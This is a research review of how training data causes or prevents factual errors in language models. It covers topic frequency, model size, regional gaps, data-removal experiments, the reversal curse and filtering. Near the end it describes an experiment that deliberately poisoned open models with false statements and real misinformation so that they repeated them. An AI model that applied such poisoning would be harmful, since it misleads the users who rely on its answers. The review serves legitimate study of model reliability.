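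Counts from five separately collected corpora ranked the questions in nearly the same order, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.97. A fact rare in one corpus is therefore usually rare in the others, as expected if the gaps are systematic. For this reason, Kandpal and colleagues doubt that adding more sources would help much.

The results apply to facts that people seldom write down, but not to facts that are missing altogether, because Kandpal and colleagues dropped every question for which the program found no documents. They suspected that the program had failed to recognise a name in these cases.

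### Model size and topic frequency

Recall is easy to test with scholarly references because a program can look them up. References also matter for the theory of hallucination because the monofact rate does not explain why models invent them. Smith, Shock and colleagues (*Predictable Confabulations*, 2026) asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics and received 8,913. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million published works, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32.

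A service called SourceVerify searched scholarly databases and scored how well each reference matched a real work. A language model then judged whether the reference was relevant to the topic. Multiplying the two scores gave a quality score from 0 to 1. Smith co-founded SourceVerify, so the other four authors checked its accuracy. In 301 comparisons with human ratings, it accepted no invented references but failed to confirm 17 real ones, all of which contained a mistake.

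For 16 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, Smith and colleagues fitted the formula

quality = *σ*(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19).

Here *P* is the number of parameters in billions and *S* is the number of published works on the topic. The function *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The formula predicts the following quality scores:

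| Parameters | Climate change | Rural school dropout |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |

By this formula, making a model ten times larger helps as much as having over a thousand times more published works on the topic. Even so, a model would need tens of trillions of parameters to score 0.90 on rural school dropout. The largest model tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on rural school dropout.

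The formula explains 60% of the variation in quality across the 384 combinations of model and topic. Model size alone explains 42%, and topic frequency adds 18 percentage points. Within each of the four model families, the formula explains between 74% and 94%. But each family has only three to six models, and these fits seem to use each model's average over all topics, which is easier to predict than its score on a single topic.

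Quality rose with the number of published works for 37 of the 38 models, though for a few the correlation was close to zero. Larger models also recalled papers that were less famous. The real papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. A model with 1 billion parameters gave nine references on political science, and eight of them were the same book with different years.

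Smith and colleagues explain the formula in terms of signal and noise. A model represents concepts as directions in a high-dimensional space. It learns more concepts than the space has dimensions, so the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. When the model retrieves one fact, the overlapping directions add noise. Two random directions in *N* dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√*N*, so a model with four times as many usable dimensions has about half the noise. More mentions in the training text strengthen the signal, and the model recalls the fact if the signal exceeds the noise. The logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio has one term for frequency and one for model size, as in the formula.

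The results are consistent with this account but do not rule out others. The account assumes that signal strength and usable dimensions follow power laws, which Smith and colleagues could not check separately. Larger models also have an advantage under Guo and Li's theory of limited memory.

Smith and colleagues did not have the models' training text, so they used the number of published works on a topic as a proxy for its frequency in the corpus. But a topic with more published works also has more possible correct answers. To give ten real references on rural school dropout, a model must recall nearly a third of the 32 published works, whereas for climate change it can give any ten of 1.2 million. Part of the apparent effect of frequency may therefore come from the number of correct answers.

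### Differences between countries

Systematic gaps should also produce errors that follow a pattern, such as differences in accuracy between countries. In *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) asked eight models 100 questions about Nigeria's population and health statistics, then the same questions about the United Kingdom and the United States. In English, the models averaged 20% correct for Nigeria, 49% for the UK and 50% for the US. No model scored above 31% on the Nigerian questions in any of the five languages tested.

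The language of the questions also mattered, but less. When the questions were in Yoruba, the average for Nigeria fell to 11%. Letting the models answer these questions in English raised it by only 1.9 percentage points, so expressing the answer in Yoruba was not their main difficulty.

The US has a much larger presence online than the UK, yet the models did equally well on both. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that online prominence cannot explain the low scores for Nigeria. This conclusion is too strong, because prominence might matter only up to a level that both the US and the UK have passed. The number of texts about a country is also a poor measure of how often they state a particular statistic. Kandpal and colleagues found that when few documents mentioned a question's subject and answer together, the number of mentions of either one alone no longer predicted accuracy.

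The kind of fact made an even larger difference. Afolabi and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5 in English on all 54 African countries. It correctly answered 98% of questions about politics and 96% about culture, but only 26% about statistics. They suggest that African statistics are mostly in tables inside PDF reports and seldom appear in prose. Filters like the Olmo team's, which remove documents with many tables or numbers, would make these statistics even rarer in training text. But British and American figures also come from official tables, so the format alone cannot explain the gap. Journalists may repeat British and American figures more often, though Afolabi and colleagues did not count how often any of the statistics appear in training text.

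The size of the gap is also uncertain. One survey report supplied 81 of the 100 Nigerian answers, so a model that had not learned that report would miss most of them. Some British and American answers may also be easier to guess, such as those about access to clean water, which nearly everyone there has.

*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) also found large differences between subjects when it tested models on questions to which sources give two different answers. On average, models gave both answers for 38.7% of questions about people, organisations and events, 12.0% of those about government and civic affairs, and 6.2% of those about consumer products. The paper suggests that developers' heavy use of Wikipedia may partly explain these differences, since Wikipedia covers prominent people far better than product prices.

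Other studies have found regional gaps, though the pattern varies:

- In *ListQA* (2026), which tests recall of lists from Wikipedia, models from every family did worst on African and Asian content. However, 78% of the questions concerned North America.
- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the US, but only 12% of those about Ethiopia.
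- *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (2026) found that eight of ten models scored highest on vocabulary from Spain. Average scores were lowest for Equatorial Guinea and Chile. Gaps can therefore exist within a single language, though a shortage of text seems an unlikely explanation for Chile.
- *Remembering Unequally* (2025) tested recall of researchers' co-authors. Models did better on highly cited researchers, but the regional pattern depended on the model and on the database used to check the answers.
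- In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), the model Velvet-14B answered 66% of trivia questions about Africa correctly and 59% of those about Europe. The writers may have chosen especially well-known facts about Africa.

### What a count measures

Counting how often a corpus states a fact is difficult. Kandpal and colleagues read a sample of 300 documents that their program had counted as relevant to a question. Only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some relevant information.

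In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) developed a more accurate way to find passages about a subject, by labelling mentions of people, places and other subjects throughout English Wikipedia. A text search for "Buffalo" can return passages about the city, the animal or the football team, and can miss a later sentence that calls the football team "the team". They compared their labels with text searches for 1,000 subjects, using a language model to judge the results. Searching by label found more correct passages for 66% to 80% of the subjects, depending on the text search method used for comparison.

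More than 97% of the passages found through the labels were correct. The share fell to 84% for an exact search for the subject's usual name as the number of results grew, and to 27% for a search that ignored capital letters and included alternative names. Counts from text-search tools such as Infini-gram may therefore miss many real mentions of a subject and include many false ones.

Gottesman and colleagues then trained small models, with up to 1 billion parameters, on the labelled text. Accuracy correlated more strongly with the number of passages mentioning both a question's subject and its answer than with mentions of either one alone or views of the subject's Wikipedia page. During training, however, the largest model learned some facts that appeared only a few times and forgot others that appeared more than 1,000 times. Among the most frequent facts, it did better when the text named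 both the subject and the answer instead of using words such as "he".

Researchers who cannot search a model's training text often use Wikipedia page views to estimate how often it mentions a subject. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, compared page views with counts of mentions in the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train two Olmo models. The correlation was 0.76 overall, but only 0.10 among the rarest subjects. The overall figure is probably inflated, because the sample contained only very common and very rare subjects. Page views seem least reliable for rare subjects, where models make the most errors.

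The name used for a subject can also affect whether a model recalls a fact. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked Pythia-12B for the occupation of the musician David Guetta, and it correctly answered "DJ". It answered "actor" when they used his pseudonym, Jack Back, so a wrong answer does not prove that the model never learned the fact. In a preliminary test, changing the name led to inconsistent answers for 23.7% of question pairs. Accuracy rose with both the frequency of the name used and the subject's total frequency under all its names.

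*MemoReason* (2026) compared a model's accuracy on documents with real names and on versions with invented ones. The average frequency of the real names in the training text did not predict how much they improved accuracy (the correlation was −0.10, with a margin of error that included zero). This is a weak test of whether the model had learned the facts, because a document can contain common names and still report an obscure event.

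Counts of exact wording are an even poorer predictor of what a model knows. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, counted short token sequences in the 1.3-trillion-token RedPajama corpus and used the counts for each question to predict whether a model trained on that corpus would answer correctly. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the counts scored only about 0.6 for general knowledge questions.

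In one standard set of such questions, 21% of four-token sequences and 44% of five-token sequences never appeared in the corpus, including the ordinary phrase "asked king to send him". Models therefore often have to answer questions whose exact wording they have never seen, although the corpus may still state the answer in other words.

### Facts seen once and scientific discovery

In Kalai and Vempala's theory, a high monofact rate leads to more false statements. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* found that it can also lead to more discoveries. The researchers trained two open models to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties, and varied the share of training examples whose combination of elements appeared only once. As this share rose, the models more often produced the exact formulas of materials that appeared in a database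 only after the training examples were collected. A similar experiment with changes to DNA sequences had the same result.

The effect persisted when the researchers held the number of different element combinations constant. But when they repeated the final stage of training three or five times, a higher share no longer led to more discoveries. In a test on unseen materials from the same database version as the training examples, false proposals increased along with discoveries.

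The researchers set the share of rare examples themselves, so this is stronger evidence of cause and effect than a correlation. However, it concerns further training on specialised data, not a whole pretraining corpus. The researchers also counted combinations of elements, or similar DNA sequences, rather than individual facts. Chemistry follows rules that a model can learn from many different examples, so the result may not extend to arbitrary facts such as birthdays.

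### Other reasons why models recall frequent facts better

Questions about common facts might be easier than questions about rare ones. Kandpal and colleagues tested this by comparing people's accuracy on both. People did better on the questions about rare facts, perhaps because those questions tended to be simpler. But they had the relevant text in front of them, so the test measured how hard the questions were to answer by reading, not how hard the facts were to remember.

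Facts that are written often also tend to be worded in more ways. If 10,000 documents state a fact, they probably phrase it differently and use several names for its subject, so a simple count cannot show whether a model benefits from the repetition or the variety.

Well-known subjects also have more related facts written about them, so a model has more clues to guess from than it has for obscure subjects. For example, a model that has learned about Dante's part in Florentine politics could guess that he was born in Florence, even if it had not retained a statement of his birthplace.

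A model may get some answers right by relying only on how often things are mentioned. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison in Language Models*, found a correlation of 0.62 between a country's area and its number of mentions in a training corpus, both on logarithmic scales. A model that always picks the more frequently mentioned country as the larger one will therefore often be right without knowing either area. It would be wrong about France and Brazil, because France is mentioned about three times as often but Brazil is about 15 times as large.

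Early in training, the models that Chan and colleagues studied tended to choose the country that the training text mentioned more often. This tendency weakened later but did not disappear. In small models, it was much weaker when the training text mentioned all countries about equally often. Frequency can therefore affect a model's answers even when the model has not learned the fact.

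## Experiments that add, remove or repeat training text

To test whether a model correctly answers where Dante was born because many documents state it, researchers can train one model on the original text and another on the text without those documents, keeping everything else the same. Any difference between the models beyond the normal variation between training runs must come from removing the documents. Counting the documents that state the fact cannot rule out that the model relies on other clues in the text.

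Removing documents can have side effects, however. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Kandpal and colleagues removed every document that contained both the subject and the answer of certain questions, then trained a new model on the rest. The removed documents made up 30% of the corpus. Removing that much text also changes how often words appear and which topics the corpus covers.

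### Rewriting part of a training run

Nadkarni and colleagues made smaller cuts. They used two open models, OLMo 2 with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, because the developers had published the training text in its original order. Their method also relies on checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. It has three steps:

1. Choose facts, such as the capital of Greece, that the model first answered correctly at a certain checkpoint and still answered correctly later.
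2. Find related documents in the text that the model processed just before that checkpoint.
3. Replace them with unrelated documents, return to the previous checkpoint and train again on the changed text.

They repeated each run three or five times, because even identical runs gave slightly different results.

For simple facts, the researchers first replaced documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer, such as Greece and Athens. These made up 0.5% to 4.7% of all documents. Accuracy fell but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the score for always giving the most common answer. When the researchers replaced every document that mentioned either the subject or the answer, 17% to 44% of the total, the models did not learn the facts at all. Accuracy on other facts hardly moved, so general damage to the training text cannot explain the result.

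The researchers also moved documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer from later to earlier training text. The models then learned more of the facts early, though not all of them.

Exam questions often have no single subject to search for, so here the researchers used a keyword search to find the documents most relevant to each question. The table shows how removing or adding those documents changed accuracy. MMLU covers 57 school and university subjects, and the other two tests cover science. Random guessing would score 25%.

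| Test | Parameters | Questions just learned: original text | Documents removed | Questions not yet learned: original text | Documents added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1 billion | 89.8% | 76.0% | 21.3% | 29.1% |
| MMLU | 7 billion | 84.8% | 46.8% | 13.6% | 53.7% |
| OpenBookQA | 1 billion | 88.7% | 70.2% | 15.2% | 22.7% |
| OpenBookQA | 7 billion | 78.0% | 65.3% | 14.9% | 34.5% |
| SciQ | 1 billion | 89.8% | 48.3% | 20.4% | 47.1% |
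| SciQ | 7 billion | 80.6% | 50.6% | 11.9% | 59.4% |

Every removal lowered accuracy and every addition raised it, which is good evidence that the documents help cause learning. But models sometimes learned a fact even after documents were removed, and sometimes failed to learn one after documents were added. Earlier text may already have supplied part of the answer, or the model may have combined clues from several documents.

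The search was also imprecise. GPT-5 judged samples of the matched documents and found that only 10% to 61% contained enough information to answer the question, depending on the test and the search method. The researchers therefore removed many irrelevant documents and probably missed some relevant ones.

Another experiment concerned misjudged frequencies. Two models were given sentences about two people with different jobs and had to identify which person "he" or "she" referred to. They did better when the pronoun matched the sex of most people in that person's job. Nadkarni and colleagues then swapped the pronouns in documents that mentioned these jobs, which changed less than 1% of the tokens. The gap narrowed in both models, for jobs held mostly by men and for those held mostly by women.

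These experiments are close to the ideal test of reporting bias, in which two corpora differ only in how often they mention yellow bananas. When the researchers changed how often certain words appeared together, the models' errors changed too. But each experiment covered only 150 or 500 steps early in training, and later text might have reduced the effects.

### How much must go before a fact is unseen

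Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, studied how thoroughly researchers must remove a fact before they can treat it as missing. They took a 572-million-parameter model trained on English text and code, and further trained several copies of it, each on a different version of about 60 billion tokens of Persian web text.

The test covered 500 facts, such as Albert Einstein's death in Princeton. For each fact, the model had to choose between the right answer and four plausible wrong ones. For a question about where an Iranian writer was born, for example, the wrong answers were other large Iranian cities.

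| Persian training text | Share of tokens removed | Correct in Persian |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 26.0% |
| Complete | 0% | 46.6% |
| Without sentences naming both subject and answer | 0.61% | 40.0% |
| Without any sentence naming the subject | 8.50% | 32.4% |
| Sentences naming the subject replaced by neutral ones | 8.09% | 28.0% |
| Without randomly chosen sentences on other subjects | 7.79% | 47.2% |

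Random guessing would score 20%, but the model scored 26.0% before it had any Persian training, so 26.0% is the more realistic minimum.

Removing the sentences that named both the subject and the answer left much of the model's knowledge intact. It still got 30.1% of the Persian questions right even when it failed the English version, so that knowledge probably did not come from English text. When the researchers removed every sentence naming the subject, this share fell to 24.4%, close to the 24.1% for the model without Persian training. Oji and colleagues suspect that the model learns facts from passages that spread them over several sentences, as an article might by naming Einstein in one sentence and mentioning Princeton in the next.

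The last row of the table is a control for the amount of text removed. Deleting a similar amount at random, while keeping every sentence about the tested facts, did not lower accuracy, so the loss of relevant sentences caused the drop rather than the smaller corpus.

The experiment also found that some knowledge transferred from English to Persian, but most did not. After the researchers removed every Persian sentence about a subject, the model correctly answered 39.9% of the Persian questions about facts it could recall in English and 24.4% of those about facts it couldn't.

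Facts about Iran and the Persian-speaking world transferred least from English to Persian. The model answered correctly in Persian for only 25.0% of those it knew in English, compared with 41.5% for facts about subjects known worldwide. A typical Persian subject appeared 284 times in the English text, and a typical worldwide subject about 196,000 times. Even among subjects mentioned 1 million to 10 million times in English, the model got 51% right without Persian text about them and 82% with it.

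Text in a large language is therefore a poor substitute for missing text in a smaller one, at least in this case. English and Persian use different scripts, which may make the transfer harder, and the researchers tested only one small model size.

The model scored higher when the wrong answers were easier to rule out. Without any Persian sentences about the subjects, its score rose from 32.4% to 42.4% when the researchers drew the wrong answers at random. A model that links an Iranian name with Iranian cities can often rule out Berlin or Paris without having learned where the person was born. The test also required an answer every time, so it could not show whether the model would answer "I don't know" if that were an option.

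### Repeating true statements

A researcher can also leave every fact in the text and vary how often each one appears. Miao and Kearns did this in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2026) to test Kalai and Vempala's prediction that a higher monofact rate leads to more false statements.

They took facts from the film database IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They copied each fact a random number of times and drew 10,000 training statements from the resulting pool. The numbers of copies followed a Pareto distribution, in which most facts have few copies and a few facts have very many:

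*f*(*x*) = *γ* / *x*ᵞ⁺¹, for *x* ≥ 1.

Here *f*(*x*) is the probability density of having *x* copies. With a small *γ*, more facts have many copies, which lowers the monofact rate, while a large *γ* leaves most facts with a single copy.

The researchers first trained bigram models, which choose each item in a statement based only on the item before it. As the monofact rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of the models' statements that were false rose nearly linearly from about 0 to about 50%, even though every training statement was true.

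A bigram model can produce a falsehood by joining true pairs. For example, if an actor's co-star made another film without that actor, the model may put all three together. More capable models can avoid some of these mistakes, so the slope of the line may not apply to them. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied with the model and the data, and drew conclusions only from its direction.

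They then trained four small pretrained models on biographies of invented people. Again, lower monofact rates went with fewer false statements. In one experiment with T5-Small, the monofact rate was about 28%. When they repeated a random 5% of the examples ten times for the last third of training, the share of false statements the model generated fell by about 40%.

Repeating selected examples reduces false statements by making the model badly calibrated. If each chosen example counts ten times, 5% of the examples make up about 34% of the text in that stage. The model learns to give those statements far more probability than their share of the original text, which leaves less for statements it is uncertain about, where it can't tell facts it has seen once from plausible falsehoods. In Kalai and Vempala's formula, greater miscalibration lowers the minimum rate of false statements. Repeating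 every example equally would not help, because the proportions would stay the same. When the researchers did this with the bigram models, the error rate returned to its original level.

The benefit is limited because the 40% figure covers only false statements in biographies that the model generated freely, where it could improve by writing more often about people it knew well. When the researchers asked for particular details about particular people, accuracy stayed roughly the same, whereas ordinary training would have kept improving it slowly. Repeating one person's birthday in the training text does not teach a model other people's birthdays. Most users choose the subject themselves, so this second result is more relevant to them.

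The effect of repetition also varied by model. GPT-2 made more false statements when the repetition came at the end of training. When it came at the start, the rate of false statements fell by only 8% to 10%. Repeating examples at both stages did not help any of the four models. Miao and Kearns argue that developers should not remove every duplicate, but warn that a model may bring up the repeated facts too often.

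### Facts written in only one direction

Training text can state a fact in one direction and omit the other. A sentence that begins with a composer's name and ends with a piece of music trains a model to predict the piece from the name, but not the name from the piece. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed that models trained on a fact in one direction often fail to predict it in the other.

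Researchers wrote facts about invented people, such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*", and trained GPT-3 further on 30 wordings of each. For some facts the name always came first, and for others the description did. The table shows how often the largest version of GPT-3 then answered correctly.

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
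|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the training text put the name before the description, the model, given only the description, assigned the right name no more probability than a random one. Larger models did no better, and neither did models trained on other facts in both orders. But models could easily reverse a sentence in the prompt, so the problem lay in what they had learned from training, not in a general inability to reverse a statement.

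Swapping the two halves of a sentence does not always give a valid reverse, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out. A test must specify the correct inverse relation, such as "is the child of" for "is the parent of".

Reporting bias could produce the same omission in ordinary text. People write about Tom Cruise and sometimes mention that his mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but few start with her. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it succeeded 79% of the time. When they gave it the parents it had named and asked for the celebrity child, it succeeded 33% of the time. They suggest that the training text seldom puts parents first, but they could not check GPT-4's corpus. Training to protect people's privacy might also have made GPT-4 less likely to answer, although Llama base models, which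 had no such training, showed the same pattern.

More text of the same kind does not solve the reversal curse, which persists even after training on trillions of tokens, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*. They attribute this to Zipf's law, the tendency for a few things to appear very often in text and most to appear rarely. They had more success when they also trained models on reversed text, keeping names and other chosen phrases in their normal order.

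In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models to restore words hidden from sentences. BERT then answered 86.4% of reverse questions about the invented celebrities correctly, and a version of Google's Gemma 3 answered 45.0%. Both fell to 0% when the training never hid the name that the reverse question asked for. The models seemed to store the two directions as separate entries, so learning one did not teach them the other.

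Changing the mix of training examples can also help. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) used this method to raise a 1-billion-parameter model's success rate on reverse questions from almost zero to 50%.

In the strongest models, the gap between forward and reverse questions is much smaller for real facts than for invented ones. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They considered a fact stored if the model could supply it when given the passage leading up to it. Without reasoning first, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when the question followed Wikipedia's order and 74% when the question reversed that order. Reasoning narrowed the gap from nine percentage points to two. In multiple-choice tests, reverse questions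 were no harder for any of the models.

Calderon and colleagues conclude that models have often learned the connection but cannot always retrieve it. This conclusion fits their results and does not contradict the earlier experiment, because the invented facts appeared in only one order, while other web pages may state a Wikipedia fact in the opposite order. Multiple-choice questions also supply the name that the model would otherwise have to recall.

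### Filters and deliberate removal

Developers remove training text for practical reasons, and a few experiments have measured how this affects models. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters each on differently filtered corpora. They then gave the models the same further training and tested them on questions from many fields.

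Three of the study's filters removed similar amounts of text from the web corpus C4 but affected average scores differently. Removing the 27% of text that a classifier rated lowest in quality raised scores by 1.2%, while removing the 27% it rated highest lowered them by 3.1%. Removing the 24% rated most toxic lowered them by 2.0%. Models trained after heavy toxicity filtering were also worse at recognising toxic text, presumably because they had seen so little of it.

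Even the useful quality filter lowered scores on questions about books by 3.5%, and a stricter version that removed more than half of the corpus lowered them by 6.7%.

The researchers also removed whole sources from another corpus, the Pile. The table shows the change in scores compared with a model trained on the full corpus.

| Source removed | Share of corpus removed | Biomedical questions | Academic questions | Average, all fields |
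|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed (biomedical papers) | 15% | −5.8% | −1.5% | −1.2% |
| Other academic text | 13% | −0.9% | +2.2% | +0.2% |
| Books | 7% | 0.0% | −1.6% | −2.7% |
| Common Crawl (web pages) | 27% | −4.6% | −5.9% | −4.8% |

Removing PubMed hurt biomedical answers most. Removing web pages hurt academic answers, but removing academic text did not. Longpre and colleagues suggest that web pages and books cover many of the same topics. Removing a source therefore creates a gap only for facts that the remaining sources lack. This also helps to explain why Fan and colleagues found so little effect from excluding sites that had opted out. Each row comes from a single model, so differences of a percentage point or two may be due to chance.

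The age of the training text had a similar effect. Longpre and colleagues trained models on web text collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 or 2022, and found that the models did worse on tests from other years. Further training on text from the same year as the test did not completely fix this. Performance dropped more when the test was newer than the pretraining text.

Developers sometimes create a gap deliberately. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in its apps and said it would publish downloadable weights by 4 November. Constantin reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), an article for The Next Web, that the company had removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training to limit misuse. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of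 the tasks, compared with 81% for the released model and 33.3% for its predecessor, K3.

The cuts therefore reduced the improvement over K3 by about a sixth. The effect may have been this small partly because K3.1 Pro was built from K3. Moonshot's announcement on its Kimi website describes it as a version of K3 with much more post-training, and if the cuts applied only to that later training, they could not remove what K3 had already learned. Hacking also relies largely on general programming skill, which the company was trying to improve, and a model can rebuild a skill from related material much more easily than it can work out an isolated fact such as a stranger's birthday.

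### From small experiments to large models

Experiments that change the training text use smaller models, short stretches of training and invented facts, because training a leading model twice would be very expensive. Nobody has published a comparison of two versions of a leading model that differ only in whether their pretraining text contained certain facts.

The basic result should hold for models of any size, because if a fact is arbitrary and no text provides it or a clue to it, a larger model has nothing more to learn from. How large the effects are at other model sizes is less certain. In the exam experiment, adding relevant documents helped the 7-billion-parameter model more than the smaller one on all three tests, but the effect of removing them had no consistent relationship with model size. Repetition had different effects in T5 and GPT-2, which is a good reason not to apply the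 40% figure to current assistants.

Experiments with invented people probably exaggerate the harm done when text omits ordinary knowledge. A model has no other source of information about an invented composer, but it can learn the color of bananas from descriptions of ripening, paint and raincoats. None of these experiments removed the kind of fact that writers omit because it is obvious, such as the need to bring a car to a car wash. They provide strong evidence about the effects of missing names, places and dates, but only indirect evidence about missing common sense.

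Larger models also store facts that smaller ones miss. Calderon and colleagues found that the smallest Gemma 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, had stored 15% of the Wikipedia facts they tested, compared with 77% for the 27-billion-parameter version and 95% to 98% for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Removing all but a few mentions of a fact from the training text might therefore prevent a small model from storing it, but not a large one.

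However, a model can fail to recall a fact it has stored. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most-viewed Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed. Without reasoning first, it could recall 84.6% of the stored facts from the most-viewed pages, but only 63.3% of those from the least-viewed.

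## Tests of the garbage-in, garbage-out explanation

Missing text causes some errors, but "garbage in, garbage out" is a simpler explanation, in which models make false statements because their training text contains them. The strongest version implies that models will repeat common falsehoods more reliably as they get better at predicting text. Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith (2023), in *Language Models*, give the example of the claim that vaccines cause autism, which a model may learn as a pattern if it appears often enough in the training text.

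Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested the explanation directly in *Misinformation Without Triggers*. They continued training eight open models on text that included 1,000 false statements about the capital of each target country, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". Control models received true statements in the same places. After training on the false statements, the models gave the false capital a higher probability than the true one in 95.8% to 100% of cases.

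The researchers also used real misinformation. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action of various kinds, and police had charged 24 of them over deliberately lit fires. The researchers trained a model on text that included 100 passages from the misleading posts (1.76% of the total), then prompted it for summaries and briefings about the fires. Of its 36 answers, 15 included the claim that there had been arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text.

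These experiments show that false text can cause false answers, but not how many of the errors users see come from it.

### Popular misconceptions

The best-known test of the explanation is TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote the questions to elicit imitative falsehoods, their term for false answers that have a high probability in the training text. People judged the best model, a version of GPT-3, truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant.

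Larger models generally did worse. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model replied only that you smash a mirror, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. This is expected if models that predict text better also predict superstitions better.

The questions might also have been unfair to GPT-3, because Lin and colleagues chose 437 of them after discarding candidates that the largest GPT-3 consistently answered correctly. But models from another family, which they had not used to choose questions, also did worse as they got larger. The researchers also changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and larger models did better on these versions. Rewording the original questions made little difference. The evidence for imitation is therefore good, though it comes from patterns in the answers rather than a search of the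 training text.

Later models do not follow the pattern. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* (2025), a post by the benchmark's creators, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably came close to human performance, and that scores now seem to rise with size even among base models. Assistants still scored well above base models of similar general ability, which suggests that post-training helps. The web contains both popular myths and corrections of them, and larger models may be better at learning which answer suits a factual question.

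Much of the evidence for this improvement comes from multiple-choice versions of the test, which can often be answered correctly without reading the questions. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, TurnTrout (2025) showed that simple rules could in theory score 79.6% on the original version without the questions. The benchmark's creators responded with a version that has only two answers per question. But in *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) could still pick the true answer 68.9% of the time from six features of its wording, such as its length and the number of negations. According to the paper's project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. Namjoo and colleagues also report that a language model fine-tuned to choose between the answers without the question scored 83% in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language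 Model Evaluation* (2025).

These flaws make it harder to tell how much later models have improved. They do not affect the original comparison of 58% with 94%, which came from people's judgments of written answers. The benchmark's creators say they don't know whether the new trend also holds for written answers.

Even a perfect version of TruthfulQA could not measure how many language model errors come from false text, because all its questions concern misconceptions. To estimate that, researchers have to start from ordinary errors and look for their source.

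### Tracing errors to training text

Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALOGEN*, collected about 150,000 responses from 14 models on nine kinds of task. Their software split the responses into separate claims and checked each against a suitable source, such as the official index of Python packages. For some tasks, they then searched training corpora and sorted the errors into three types:

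- *Type A*: the correct fact was in the corpus.
- *Type B*: the corpus contained the wrong statement, or contained a statement that the model took out of context.
- *Type C*: the corpus contained neither the correct fact nor the wrong one.

An error can belong to both A and B. For example, a corpus may contain both accurate reports that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and conspiracy theories that he was born in Kenya.

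The results varied greatly by task:

| Task | Result of the search |
|---|---|
| Writing Python programs | 38% to 72% of each model's invented package names were in the corpus |
| Naming where US senators studied | The correct college was commonly in the corpus |
| Describing a meeting between two historical figures who could not have met | The two names rarely appeared in the same document |
| Summarising a news article | 83% of errors came from misreading the article, and 17% added outside information |

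The package names seem to be the best evidence for "garbage in, garbage out". Of the 29 names Llama 3 70B invented, 21 were in the corpus. But when Ravichander and colleagues read some of the matching documents, they found ordinary code that was not false. Some names belonged to files in the programmer's own project, and others to old packages, parts of larger packages or code in another programming language.

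Some packages also have different names in the index and in programs. For example, `rest_framework` was on the list of invented names, but it is the correct import name for a real package indexed as `djangorestframework`. Type B therefore includes both false statements and true ones that the model used in the wrong place, and only the false ones are "garbage".

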